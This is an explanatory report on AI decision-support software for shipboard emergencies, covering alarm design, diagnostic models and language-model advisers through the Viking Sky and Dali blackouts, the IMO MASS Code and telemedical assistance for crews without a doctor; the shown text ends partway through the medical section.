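# AI decision support in emergencies at sea: testing, human override and accountability

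## Who handles an emergency on board, and what the systems do

A ship's decision support system is software that warns the crew of a problem, diagnoses its likely cause or recommends what to do, while a person decides and acts. Ships have carried simple versions for decades, such as alarm panels and stability computers. Engine makers, software firms and research groups have since added models that learn from sensor data and, more recently, language models, the technology behind chatbots. All of these matter most when a small crew has to handle an emergency far from help.

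The time a crew has to respond varies widely. Suppose a cargo ship leaving port at 8 knots loses all electrical power (a blackout) one nautical mile from shallow water. On most ships the main engine needs electric pumps for oil, cooling water and fuel, so the ship loses propulsion too. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, requires an emergency generator that starts automatically within 45 seconds, but it powers equipment such as emergency lighting, radios and steering, not propulsion. At 8 knots the ship covers about 250 metres a minute and would reach the shallows in seven or eight minutes, or somewhat longer because it is slowing down. In that time the engineers have to work out why the power failed, choose which generator to start and restart the engine, while the officers on the bridge decide whether to drop an anchor.

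Now suppose a deckhand on another ship, five days from port, has a slight fever and pain that has moved from around his navel to the lower right of his belly. This looks like appendicitis, but several other conditions look much the same, and the ship has no scanner, laboratory or surgeon. The crew can start antibiotics and carry on, turn towards a nearer port, or steer for a point that a rescue helicopter can reach. Taking two hours to examine him again and talk to a doctor would do little harm and probably improve the decision, but a delay of two days could kill him. Software that needs ten minutes to produce an answer is therefore fast enough here, although it would be too slow to help in the blackout.

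### The people

The master (the captain) commands the ship, makes the final decision in both cases and is legally responsible for it. A chief engineer leads a handful of engineers who run the machinery. On many ships nobody is in the engine room at night and alarms ring in the duty engineer's cabin, so the engineer may spend the first minutes of a blackout getting dressed and running down several decks. A deck officer who has taken a short medical course usually provides medical care, using a medicine chest and a handbook.

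There is more expertise ashore, but it takes longer to reach. Doctors at a telemedical maritime assistance service (TMAS) advise ships by radio, telephone, e-mail or video. The shipping company's technical staff know the ship and can approve the cost of a diversion. The engine maker's service staff know the engine type and may already be receiving data from the ship's engine. A rescue coordination centre can send helicopters, lifeboats and tugs, but for a ship five days out it can often do little more than look for another ship nearby with a doctor on board.

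Almost none of these people can help in the first five minutes of a blackout, so software on the ship only has to improve on the engineer's memory and a checklist. In the appendicitis case, it has to add something to a conversation with a doctor, which is much harder.

### What the software does, and how

A system can alert, diagnose and recommend. In the blackout, an alert might be a warning that one generator's fuel pressure is falling, half a minute before the lights go out. A diagnosis would be that a filter has clogged and the electrical side has no fault. A recommendation would be to start the standby generator and leave the failed one alone.

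Each job needs more information than the one before. An alert needs only a departure from normal. A diagnosis needs a model of causes, and a recommendation also needs an account of what this crew can do, how long it takes and what happens if it fails. A missed alert leaves the crew roughly where it would have been without the system, unless the crew had stopped watching the gauges because it trusted the alarm. A wrong recommendation can send the only engineer on duty to the wrong machine, which in the blackout could use up all the available time.

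The software also comes in three kinds, each of which can do any of the jobs, with varying success. The oldest kind follows fixed rules. For example, an engineer sets an alarm to sound when oil pressure falls below some limit, and the same reading always produces the same alarm. Anyone can inspect the rule, but it covers only what its author foresaw.

Other systems use a statistical model trained on sensor data. The developer fits the model to recordings of temperature, pressure and vibration so that it predicts what a healthy engine should show at a given load. A growing gap between the prediction and the real reading triggers a warning, often while the reading is still inside its fixed limit. Serious failures are rare, so the recordings contain few of them, and a model that is good at spotting unusual readings may be poor at telling one cause from another.

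Language models are large neural networks trained on text to produce text. An officer can type a question and get an answer, both in ordinary words, and the software may first look up the relevant pages of a manual. A language model can handle descriptions that no programmer anticipated, but it can also give a fluent answer that is wrong, or a different answer when the officer rewords the question.

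A product can combine all three, for example by using a fixed rule to raise the alarm, a sensor model to rank the possible causes and a language model to write out the steps. A tester who looks only at the final text will not know which part caused an error.

### On board or ashore

The software can run on a computer on the ship or on servers ashore. On the ship it needs no connection, but it is limited by modest hardware, and the maker learns of its mistakes late or not at all. Running it ashore requires a satellite link, but the software can be much larger and can compare the engine with hundreds of others of the same type, and a specialist can check the output before the crew acts on it.

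When the ship loses its link to shore, software on board keeps running, but without new weather data, corrections from the maker or a second check by the specialist. Software ashore immediately becomes unavailable to the crew. Its last result may stay on the ship's screen, which is dangerous if the display does not show the result's age.

A blackout is an especially bad case because the crew loses systems just when they need advice. The satellite terminal and the computer that produces the advice both lose power unless someone has connected them to a battery or the emergency supply. SOLAS requires reserve power for the distress radio, so the crew can still call for help, but a voice channel is unsuitable for sending engine data. Advice for the first minutes of a blackout therefore has to come from a machine on board with its own battery.

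In the appendicitis case, the crew can wait an hour for the link to return or read the symptoms to a doctor over a satellite phone, so the larger system ashore may well be the better choice. This is especially true for language models, because the strongest run in data centres and the ones that fit on a ship's computer are generally weaker.

### Terms for how well it works

These terms have fixed meanings from here on:

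- Dependability is how far the crew can rely on a system to be available, correct and in time when an emergency occurs. A correct diagnosis of the blackout that appears after the ship has run aground fails on this count.
- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects. If 20 fuel pumps in a fleet fail and the software warned of 17, its sensitivity is 85%.
- Specificity is the share of normal cases that the system correctly leaves without a warning. If an engine runs healthily for 1,000 days and the software raises a false warning on 30 of them, its specificity is 97%.
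- Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the conditions in which the crew uses it. A model trained on ships in the North Sea may treat a healthy engine in the Persian Gulf as faulty, because the cooling water there is so much warmer.
- An operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system should work safely. For a flooding calculation it might include a maximum wave height.

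A maker can usually move the warning threshold to raise sensitivity and lower specificity, or the reverse, so a buyer learns very little from either figure alone.

The operational design domain also includes failed or degraded components, as well as weather and geography, under the definition that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted for autonomous ships (IMO, 2026). The IMO adds that such a system should be able to detect whether it is still inside its domain. This is hard for a trained model, because its output does not show when conditions differ from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

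### What is in use in late 2026

Crews rely mostly on the oldest kind of system. Fixed-limit alarms are standard equipment, and large passenger ships have computers on board, or a service ashore, that calculate stability after damage. Engine makers and specialist firms also sell monitoring based on sensor models as a subscription, usually with analysts ashore. The figures for breakdowns avoided come largely from the sellers, who also decide what counts as one. Independent studies mostly test such models on recorded or simulated data, which doesn't show that they help crews handle emergencies better.

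Language models built for ships' engineers or medical officers are best regarded as prototypes and pilot projects. A crew member with an internet connection can also ask a general chatbot, but it won't have been designed for that ship's engine or medicine chest.

According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the Republic of Korea submitted a paper in May 2026 on AI-based maintenance support that would help seafarers, remote operators and inspectors make decisions. Japan described the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 autonomous ship project, with trials on four vessels and two remote operations centres. The committee "noted" both, which means it received the information but does not mean that anyone checked the results. In a press statement after the same session, IMO (2026) said that the number of ships sailing without a crew was limited but that successful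 trials were increasing.

### The MASS Code and advice-only systems

At that session IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, a voluntary code that took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS chapter I (in practice, those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages) and to the centres ashore that operate them. Governments may extend it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and passenger ships, so it does not cover flooding advice on a cruise ship or ferry.

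It is less obvious whether the Code applies to an advice-only system on an ordinary crewed cargo ship. The Code covers individual autonomous functions even when people on board handle the rest, so a crewed ship is not automatically excluded. IMO defines "autonomous" equipment as equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions, and a "control action" includes acquiring or analysing information. Read literally, that could include a diagnostic model that analyses engine data by itself. The preamble also mentions technology "augmenting or replacing" what the crew does, and augmenting is a fair description of advice.

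Most of the text weighs against this reading. According to the preamble, "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS". The application clause covers a ship only if its systems enable autonomous or remote operations and the flag administration (the authority of the state where the ship is registered) judges that compliance with other rules is impracticable or insufficient. The second condition would rarely hold for an advice-only system, because the crew still does everything the existing rules require of it. The definition of override also fits the narrow reading, because it means taking over control of a function under autonomous or remote operation, and software that only advises does not control any function.

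So the answer is very probably no, although the flag administration decides and the wide definitions give it some discretion. The answer could change if the software began to act on its own diagnosis, for example by shutting down the main engine, or if staff ashore began to operate the machinery. But automatic action alone is not enough, since emergency generators on conventional ships have long started automatically.

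The Code would in any case be more useful for some of the emergencies considered here than for others, since it has chapters on machinery and stability but none on medical care. An owner could still draw on its software chapter, under which every program should have an explicit operational design domain and developers should test it throughout its life.

IMO plans to start drafting a binding version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's report of the session, several delegations called those dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious, but kept 2030 as its target for adoption and left open the possibility of a later revision.

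In the meantime, IMO wants to collect experience from ships that use the voluntary Code during what it calls an experience-building phase. The committee agreed to the phase in May, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it. That task passed to the next session, along with a reporting template and the specification of a data repository. IMO's letter of invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so there is no outcome to report yet. The papers before that session include the Korean one on maintenance support and a Saudi proposal to add human-automation interaction to the Code, which the committee had put off until this phase. Advice-only software could enter the discussion that way, though the present Code probably excludes it.

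## Machinery failures: from sensor reading to alarm and diagnosis

A warning about an engine begins as a measurement in a tank, a pipe or a bearing. Software compares the measurement with a limit or a prediction, sounds an alarm if the difference is large enough, and lists that alarm on a screen with the others. Some systems also name a likely cause and recommend an action. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so a bad reading usually leads to bad advice.

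The blackout of the cruise ship Viking Sky is a good case for tracing a fault through these steps, because investigators reconstructed it almost minute by minute. On 23 March 2019 the ship lost all power in a storm off Hustadvika, Norway, with 1,374 people on board, and drifted to within a ship's length of running aground. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), the engines that drove the generators had too little lubricating oil. When the ship rolled, the oil moved away from the suction pipe, the pump drew air, the oil pressure fell, and the protection systems shut the engines down. One of the ship's four diesel generators, generator 3, was out of service for repair.

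### One reading, from the tank to the alarm screen

Each engine draws its oil from a shallow sump tank. To measure the level, the system blew compressed air through a tube into the oil and recorded the oil's pressure against the air, which rises with depth. The automation system converted this pressure into a height, added the offset (the distance between the end of the tube and the tank bottom), rounded the result to a whole centimetre and sent it to the ship's stability computer. That computer corrected the height for the ship's tilt, converted it into a volume, rounded again and sent the volume back to the automation system, which then compared it with the alarm limit.

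The sensor could measure up to 15 metres of liquid but was used to measure about half a metre, so an error that would hardly matter in a deep tank was large here. With the two roundings, the known error came to at least 310 litres for the smaller tanks and 353 for the larger ones, out of roughly 3,000 litres in each. The stability computer also held the wrong dimensions for generator 1's tank, so its figure was 568 litres too low (the shipyard puts that error at only 46 litres). When the remote reading disagreed with a hand measurement, crew and service engineers changed the offset until the two matched. But the offset is a fixed distance in welded steel, so changing it only masked one error with another, and the readings diverged again as soon as the oil level changed.

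On the morning of the accident, a hand measurement gave 3.0 cubic metres in generator 4's tank, while the remote system gave 1.9. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority considers the hand measurement more reliable. The engineers also trusted it more, and had gradually stopped treating a low-level alarm as a sign of low oil.

Measuring by hand didn't solve the problem either, because nobody on board knew how much oil was enough. In 2016 an engineer on a sister ship had put the question to the engine maker, MAN, which referred it to the shipyard because the yard had designed the tanks. The management company knew of the exchange but issued no guidance until after the accident. Any engineer could change the alarm limits, and the system kept no record of who had changed what or why. Generator 1's low-level limit was 4.5 cubic metres in February 2017 and 3.0 that July, so even with a perfect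 sensor, the alarm would have depended on an arbitrary limit.

The alarm was also delayed until the level had stayed below the limit for a set time, between 5 and 15 seconds in the settings that investigators recovered. Such delays stop sloshing oil from triggering alarms. On this ship, though, sloshing was the hazard, because the pump lost suction when the oil moved away from the pipe for a moment. A longer delay would have meant fewer alarms but given the engineers even less warning.

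### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Engineers can have good reason to doubt an alarm even when the sensor works well. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 running hours, and the software detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal hours (a specificity of 99.9%). Over 10,000 hours, a little more than a year of continuous running, the crew can expect 0.99 real alarms and about 10 false ones (0.001 × 9,999). The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that correspond to a real fault, is 0.99 / (0.99 + 10.0), or about 9%.

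In general, if *p* is the share of hours with a fault, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate in normal hours, then

positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When faults are much rarer than false alarms, the probability that an alarm signals a real fault is roughly *ps*/*f*, where *p* is the fault rate, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false alarm rate. Improving the sensitivity from 99% to 100% would leave this probability at 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to about 50%.

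Raising the threshold cuts false alarms, but the software then misses more faults. How many more depends on how well its score separates healthy hours from faulty ones. The table below starts from the example above and assumes that the scores for healthy and faulty hours follow bell curves of the same width. The counts are for a million running hours, of which 100 contain a fault.

| False alarm rate in normal hours | False alarms | Faults missed, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are real |
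|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4 to 5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 12 to 13 | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 25 | 99% |

The first increase looks worthwhile, since it removes 900 false alarms and misses only three or four more faults. The last one removes nine false alarms and misses about 13 more faults. Results on real machinery would probably be worse than those in the table, because rough weather and sudden load changes produce more extreme healthy readings than a bell curve allows for. The right setting also depends on what the crew does with an alarm. Ten false alarms a year are acceptable for catching nearly every fault if the crew responds by walking five minutes to look at a gauge, but far too many if they respond by stopping an engine near rocks.

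These figures are for one monitored quantity. A ship that monitors 1,000 quantities, each with a false alarm in 0.1% of hours, would average one false alarm an hour.

Combining measurements that fail for different reasons is a better remedy than raising the threshold. If the software warns only when two independent signals both look wrong, and each has the error rates above, false alarms fall to about one in a million hours, sensitivity drops only to 98%, and 99% of the alarms are real. These figures hold only if the signals' errors are independent. At about 08:45 on the day of the accident, Viking Sky's system raised 88 tank-level warnings within two minutes, almost certainly because of the pressure reference that all the tank sensors shared. A program that counted them as 88 separate pieces of evidence would have reported a serious problem with the tanks.

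### The Viking Sky alarms, and what the engineers could infer

| Time | Alarm or event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 01:11 | Low oil level, generator 2 | Cleared after just over a minute |
| 23 March, 05:02, 07:04 and twice at 09:04 | Low oil level, generator 4 | Each cleared within a minute |
| 13:37 | Low oil pressure and automatic load reduction, generator 4 | Cleared within a minute |
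| 13:40 | Very low oil level, generator 1 | Cleared within 8 seconds |
| 13:45 | Generators 4 and 2 shut down | The cause appeared on the screen about 8 seconds later |
| 13:56 | Generator 2 running again | It ran for less than three minutes |
| 13:58 | Generators 1 and 2 shut down: blackout | About 1,000 alarms in 10 seconds |
| 14:12 | Engineers begin moving oil into the sump tanks | Generator 2 back on the switchboard at 14:22 |
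| 14:37 | Both propulsion motors working | The ship holds 1 to 5 knots ahead |

The engineer on watch acknowledged each alarm before the shutdowns and took no further action. The five low-level alarms were weak evidence on their own because those sensors had often been wrong. A crew member also measured the tanks by hand that morning, and the levels were logged as normal, although there was no minimum to compare them with.

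The pressure alarm at 13:37 was much stronger evidence, because engine oil pressure is measured independently of the level sensor and the alarm came from the generator that had had four low-level alarms that morning. A low oil level and low pressure that both come and go in a heavy sea suggest that a pump is drawing air. An engineer who made this connection at 13:37 would have had eight minutes before the first shutdown and 21 before the blackout. Generator 2 was back on the switchboard ten minutes after the crew started moving oil, so there was probably time to prevent the blackout, though perhaps not to save generator 4.

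The engineers had to pick the few relevant alarms out of about 50 on the 04:00 to 08:00 watch and about 150 on the next. The system removed each alarm from the screen once its condition had cleared. That suits a continuous fault, but this one came and went with the waves, so the display hid the pattern. None of the engineers mentioned the oil alarms when the watches changed. A simple rule that counted how often the same alarm had returned would have kept the pattern visible without a trained model.

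The shutdowns at 13:45 were another clue, since two engines that fail within seconds of each other probably share a cause. But about 50 other alarms arrived before the screen showed that the cause was low oil pressure. The engineers restarted generator 2 without adding oil, and it shut down again. They began to add oil 27 minutes after the first shutdowns.

The restart was hard even with the right diagnosis. An engineer had to reset the low-pressure alarm at the engine before starting the engine there, and someone also had to reset the alarm in the control room. Several attempts failed because the crew did these steps in the wrong order. They had practised for blackouts, but never for a full one with no standby generator, and the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority thinks insufficient training probably lengthened the recovery. Advice on the order of the steps, which could have been printed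 on a card, might therefore have saved as much time as advice on the cause.

### Alarm floods and the rules meant to limit them

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the crew can read and act on them. At five seconds each, an engineer would have needed about 83 minutes to read the 1,000 alarms that followed the blackout, but the ship came within its own length of grounding after 39 minutes.

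Most of those alarms were probably true, since pumps and fans do stop when the power fails. Better sensors, which reduce false alarms, therefore won't prevent such a flood of alarms. The alarm system has to rank alarms and group those with a common cause, and Viking Sky's did neither. It gave a refrigerator door left open the same priority as an engine shutdown for low oil pressure, and it kept raising oil alarms for generator 3, which was out of service. Some messages were so cryptic that engineers had to look them up or ask a colleague.

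Rules for this exist on the bridge. IMO's performance standard for bridge alert management, resolution MSC.302(87) of 2010, sorts alerts into four priorities:

- An emergency alarm means immediate danger to human life or to the ship.
- An alarm calls for immediate action to avoid a hazardous situation.
- A warning concerns a condition that is not immediately hazardous but may become so.
- A caution reports a departure from normal.

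The standard also requires that officers can distinguish alert priorities and return to the display of the highest-priority alerts with a single action, and that the system can combine several alerts of the same kind into one. Under such rules, the 88 tank warnings could have appeared as a single line, and the refrigerator door alert would have ranked far below the oil pressure alert.

But they apply to the bridge. When the yard built Viking Sky, no maritime standard gave specific criteria for engine room alarm systems. Aviation and industry ashore had gone further. European certification guidance for large aeroplanes requires a consistent scheme of warnings, cautions and advisories, and states that frequent false alerts reduce the crew's confidence in the system. British safety regulators published guidance on alarms after a refinery explosion at Milford Haven in 1994. The Norwegian Safety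 Investigation Authority (NSIA) recommended that Norway propose an engine room standard to IMO. In the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, Director General Knut Arild Hareide accepted that several findings called for action but said the authority did not endorse all of the conclusions and recommendations.

Chapter 13 of the MASS Code partly fills the gap for the ships it covers. It extends the principles of the bridge standard to alerts from every system that supports autonomous or remote operation, which can include machinery. Each situation should raise no more than one alert "if practicable", with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose an action. The design should keep the number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones. The chapter also lists events that call for an alert, such as a loss of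 redundancy or a critical system being about to leave its operational design domain. However, it sets no maximum number of alerts, and the Code excludes passenger ships, so it would not have applied to Viking Sky.

"One alert for one situation" is also difficult to program. The usual method is suppression. When the main switchboard loses power, the software holds back the alarms from everything the switchboard feeds. If the rule is too broad, it also hides the alarm that explains the blackout. A common safeguard is to keep the earliest alarm visible, assuming the cause comes first. This would have failed on Viking Sky, because the automation system polled the engines' own protection systems in turn and listed the shutdowns before their cause. Suppression rules need accurate times from the equipment that raises each alarm, and someone has to test the rules against the delays on each ship.

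### Diagnosis with trained models

The simplest use of a trained model is anomaly detection, which compares each reading with the model's prediction for a healthy engine. Suppose the model predicts an oil pressure of 4.5 bar at the current load and temperature, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 bar. A reading of 4.3 bar is then four standard deviations low, which justifies a warning even though the reading is still above a fixed alarm limit of 3.5 bar.

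The method depends on a record of healthy running, which Viking Sky could not have supplied. The ship had sailed with too little oil for a long time, so a model fitted to its records would have treated low oil as normal. Data from the sister ships would not have fixed this, since none of them had instructions on the correct level either. The management company's systems stored tank readings ashore, but only as hourly averages, which hide a dip lasting less than a minute. Many of the values were plainly wrong, and the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority declined to draw conclusions from them without other evidence.

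A model also has to allow for ordinary changes that look like faults. When one of these engines stops, about 0.8 to 1.2 cubic metres of oil drains back into its sump tank, and the same amount leaves the tank when the engine starts. Without the engine's running state as an input, the software would report a leak at every start. Slow changes are hard to detect because they can be smaller than the measurement error. The maker's nominal oil consumption for the smaller engines was 467 litres a week, and the measurement error was at least 310 litres, so normal consumption would take days to exceed the error.

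Fault classification goes further and matches a reading to a named fault, such as a clogged filter or a leaking valve. It needs labelled examples of each fault. A plain classifier always picks a fault from its list, even when the real one isn't there, unless the developer adds a "none of these" option. Overall accuracy can also be nearly meaningless when faults are rare. If a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 hours, a program that always outputs "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time but detects nothing. A buyer should ask for the sensitivity to each fault, the number of real cases used to measure it, and the number of false alarms per month.

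Estimates of a component's remaining life extrapolate from gradual wear. If the pressure drop across a filter is 0.5 bar, the limit is 0.8 bar and the drop grows by 0.02 bar a day, the filter has about 15 days left. If the true rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03 bar a day, the estimate becomes 10 to 30 days, which still helps an engineer decide whether to change the filter now or wait for the next port. The method cannot predict failures that don't develop gradually. The engines on Viking Sky, for example, lost their oil supply when the ship rolled.

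Data on failures come mainly from test benches, simulators and other ships. On a bench, engineers can clog a filter on purpose and know exactly what is wrong, but the bench doesn't reproduce the ship's rolling, and engineers won't destroy a large engine to collect examples. A simulator can easily produce thousands of failures, but only the kinds its programmers included, and its readings are cleaner than real ones. Records from other ships contain real noise and real repairs, but few serious failures, and the labels depend on what a busy engineer wrote in the maintenance log.

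How the developer divides these data for testing matters as much as where they come from. A recording of one fault on one engine may contain thousands of nearly identical minutes. If a random half goes into training and the rest into the test, the model can score very well by matching each test minute to a neighbouring minute in the training data. Keeping whole ships out of training makes the test more informative. Even nominally identical equipment can differ considerably. On Viking Sky, the offsets for the four oil tanks ranged from 60 to 110 millimetres in July 2017. By March 2019 the offset for generator 1 had changed from 110 to 80, which alone changes the calculated volume by about 360 litres. A model trained before that adjustment would have been wrong afterwards, even on the same ship.

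A model that has only passed a random split hasn't yet earned a trial with crews, in a simulator or at sea.

### Could software have diagnosed the Dali blackouts?

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power twice while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six highway workers. The ship already had much of what a monitoring system needs. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), describes an integrated system that monitored the engine, generators and auxiliary machinery, displayed diagrams of them and stored alarms. Staff ashore could follow the ship's data in real time. But the crew had four minutes and nine seconds between the first blackout and the collision.

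The ship generated electricity at high voltage, and a transformer reduced the voltage for the pumps, lights and steering. At 01:25:00 a loose wire in a control circuit opened the breaker that fed the transformer. The generators kept running, but the low-voltage side lost power, which stopped the main engine's cooling pumps. The engine shut down eight seconds later. An electrician closed the breakers by hand and restored power after 58 seconds.

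Nothing suggests that an anomaly detector could have predicted this failure. The same breaker opened again on 12 and 29 April, during the investigation, both times without a preceding alarm. Before the second of these trips, the shipbuilder's engineers had fitted extra instruments, which detected nothing unusual in load tests. The engineers found the loose wire after that trip by checking connections one at a time, four weeks after the examinations began. A label around the wire had stopped it from going fully into its socket. The NTSB found that an infrared inspection might have revealed the loose connection earlier, but that would have been a new measurement, not a better analysis of the existing ones.

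Software could probably have narrowed down the cause once the power had failed. The high-voltage side was live, the breaker was open and the low-voltage side was dead, which rules out a generator failure. When investigators later pulled the wire out, the breaker opened at once and the protective relays logged no trip. An overload or short circuit would normally leave a trip record, so the lack of one points towards the control circuit. A fixed rule could draw that inference in a second, but it couldn't have found the wire, because the ship had thousands of similar connections.

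The ship could have restored the low-voltage power the crew needed without anyone tracing the fault to the wire. If the breaker controls had been set to automatic instead of manual, the second transformer would have taken over after about 10 seconds. The NTSB found that the automatic setting would not have prevented either blackout but would have given the crew more time. It would have saved 48 seconds, probably more than a diagnostic display could have.

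The second blackout is the better case for decision support. Generators 3 and 4 were getting their fuel from a flushing pump, meant for cleaning the pipes during maintenance. Unlike the proper fuel pumps, it did not restart automatically when power returned at 01:25:58. The generators ran without it for about a minute before slowing down, and at 01:27:04 the ship again lost all but emergency power. At about 01:27:36 the chief engineer and electrician sent an engineer down to restart the pump, and it was running some 20 seconds later. An immediate message that the running generators had no working fuel pump, with the pump's location, could therefore have come in time to prevent the second blackout.

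It might not have saved the bridge. The main engine was already off, and its cooling pumps would not start until 45 seconds after power returned. The crew therefore could not have restarted the engine before about 01:26:43, less than two and a half minutes before the collision. A loaded ship of that size, already turning towards the pier, might not have responded in time.

A better opportunity came the day before, in port on 25 March, when a crew member closed an exhaust damper by mistake and caused a blackout. Generator 3 took over but failed after about five minutes because nobody had restarted the flushing pump. The same mechanism caused the second blackout under way, and the system had stored the alarms. Software that compared pump states with generator failures might have identified the weakness before departure, when there was still time to change the arrangement or at least post someone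 beside the pump.

That assumes the software had an accurate model of the ship. In the design drawings, two pairs of pumps supplied fuel to generators 3 and 4, with automatic restart and a spare in each pair. The crew had shut these off and, according to a former chief engineer, had used the flushing pump instead "for quite some time". A diagnostic program built from the drawings would have monitored the wrong pumps. It would also have needed the flushing pump's running state or the fuel pressure as an input, and a developer who regarded the pump as a cleaning tool might well have left both out.

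### Language models as technical advisers

In January 2024 the former chief engineer had described the actual fuel arrangement in an e-mail to fuel supply staff ashore, copying the operator's technical manager. A sensor model can't use an e-mail, but a language model with access to the ship's correspondence could retrieve it and compare it with the drawings. Language models look most promising for this kind of machinery work because the relevant facts are often scattered across manuals, handover notes and messages that nobody has time to read during an emergency.

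Viking Sky's documents show how the same method can go wrong. Suppose an engineer had asked such an assistant, before the storm, how much oil the sump tanks should hold. The heavy-weather checklist specified only "optimized" levels. The one specific source on board was a table on the last page of a shipyard drawing, which gave a minimum of one litre per kilowatt of engine power. That minimum is meant to keep the oil in good condition and is well below what the pump needs when the ship rolls. An assistant that quoted it would have cited a genuine document but given the engineer too low a level for the storm.

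The answer might have helped, because the tanks held less than the table's minimum and an engineer who followed the table would have added oil. But the crew might then have crossed Hustadvika believing that the tanks were safe for the weather, with a reference that seemed to confirm it. The right answer was that no document on board gave a safe level for heavy seas, and that the crew should ask the company or fill the tanks as far as the engine maker allowed. The investigators' simulation suggests that filling the tanks to the highest level MAN recommended would probably have prevented the accident.

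Language models may also help by putting cryptic alarm messages into ordinary words. But an assistant that summarised the first few seconds of the alarm flood at 13:45 would have missed the oil pressure, because the automation system hadn't listed it yet. It would have to wait before summarising, or revise its summary and make the change obvious. For a known sequence, such as resetting an engine before a restart, a fixed checklist that engineers have tried on that ship is faster and gives the same steps every time.

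Multiple-choice questions from engineers' licensing exams are convenient for testing these models but are a weak guide to how they would perform in an emergency. Each question supplies all the relevant facts and includes the correct answer among the options, whereas an engineer in a dark engine room may have incomplete facts and no list of answers. The questions may also be in the model's training data. A more realistic test would use records of real failures, giving the model everything available up to a certain moment, such as Viking Sky's alarm log as it stood at 13:37, and asking for the likely cause, the next check and any action to avoid.

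Marine engineers would then score the answers for harmful steps as well as correct ones. The tester should reword each question to see whether the advice changes, and include cases in which the documents do not contain the answer, since an invented oil level is more dangerous than a reply that none is available. A model trained on published accident reports could reproduce the cause of a famous accident without working it out, so the tester has to change the fault as well as the ship's name. The same early alarms should sometimes have a different cause, such as a failed pressure sensor in an engine with plenty of oil.

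## Medical emergencies: advice to a crew without a doctor

Most cargo ships carry no doctor, and the doctor ashore seldom speaks to the patient. In an emergency, medical software therefore usually starts from what a ship's officer has noticed, measured and written down. A poor description misleads a doctor or a program just as a bad sensor reading misleads engine software.

### From the patient to the doctor ashore

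The deckhand with suspected appendicitis is a realistic hard case. *Artificial intelligence is improving medical care at sea for seafarers* (Hansen, 2025), an article from the University of Southern Denmark, describes a very similar one. A ship's cook, five days from port, has had stomach pain for three days, and the pain is moving to his lower right side. The chief officer who must examine him took a two-week medical course two years ago and speaks limited English.

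The patient first has to explain what he feels, often in a language that neither he nor the officer speaks well. *Telemedical maritime assistance over three decades in Denmark* (Biesenbach, Laugesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 27% of the patients advised in 2024 by Radio Medical Denmark, the Danish telemedical maritime assistance service (TMAS), were Filipino, 26% were Indian and only 15% were Danish. Pain that gets worse with a cough suggests inflammation inside the belly, but a poor translation can easily reduce that description to "bad pain", which is of very little use for diagnosis.

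Next the officer examines the patient. A surgeon would press on the belly to feel whether the muscles tighten involuntarily. An officer who has never felt this can't report it reliably, and may write "soft" only because the form requires an answer. The ship has no scanner or laboratory, so the remaining evidence is temperature, pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, which an officer with short training can measure fairly well and repeat every hour.

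The officer then sends a standardised form or makes a call. In 2024, 86.7% of contacts with the Danish service came by e-mail, 13.2% by telephone and 0.1% by video. E-mail gives the doctor a record and often a photograph, and it avoids misheard words on a bad line. But the doctor can't hear whether the patient is short of breath, and every follow-up question takes another exchange of messages. *Maritime Telemedicine* (Battineni, Chintalapudi and Amenta, 2022) reports that requests from ships quite often lack the basic information a doctor needs for a diagnosis.

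The doctor advising the crew generally neither sees the patient nor talks to him directly, according to *The Use of Radio and Telemedicine by TMAS Centers* (2023), a systematic review. Denmark mostly uses senior emergency physicians with extra training in maritime work. Preparation varies elsewhere, and Stannard and Vork, in *Towards a Standardized Curriculum for TMAS doctors*, found no standard training guidelines for these doctors. A workshop of 16 people from eight countries has since proposed a curriculum.

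In Denmark a case ends in one of four ways: treatment on board, a visit to a doctor at the next port, urgent disembarkation, or immediate evacuation by helicopter or ship. The doctor and the most senior officer on board decide on evacuation together. If the patient stays, the crew can give him only what is in the medicine chest. More can go wrong after the doctor has given advice, because the officer has to understand the dose, find the right medicine and perhaps give an injection for the first time.

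### What crews call about

Biesenbach and colleagues counted every patient the Danish service advised from September 1995 to the end of 2024. The *TMAS 2023 Collaborative Report* (2023), from the seafarers' welfare charity ITF Seafarers' Trust, combines one year of cases from Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom. The two datasets use different categories and overlap for Denmark in 2023, so small differences between the columns mean little.

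| | Denmark, 1995–2024 | Six services, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or cases | 49,999 | 14,359 |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Skin | 14.6% (with allergies) | 16.1% |
| Abdomen and digestion, without teeth | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Breathing | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| Teeth | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| Heart and circulation | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| Urgent disembarkation or evacuation | 6.7% | about 11% |

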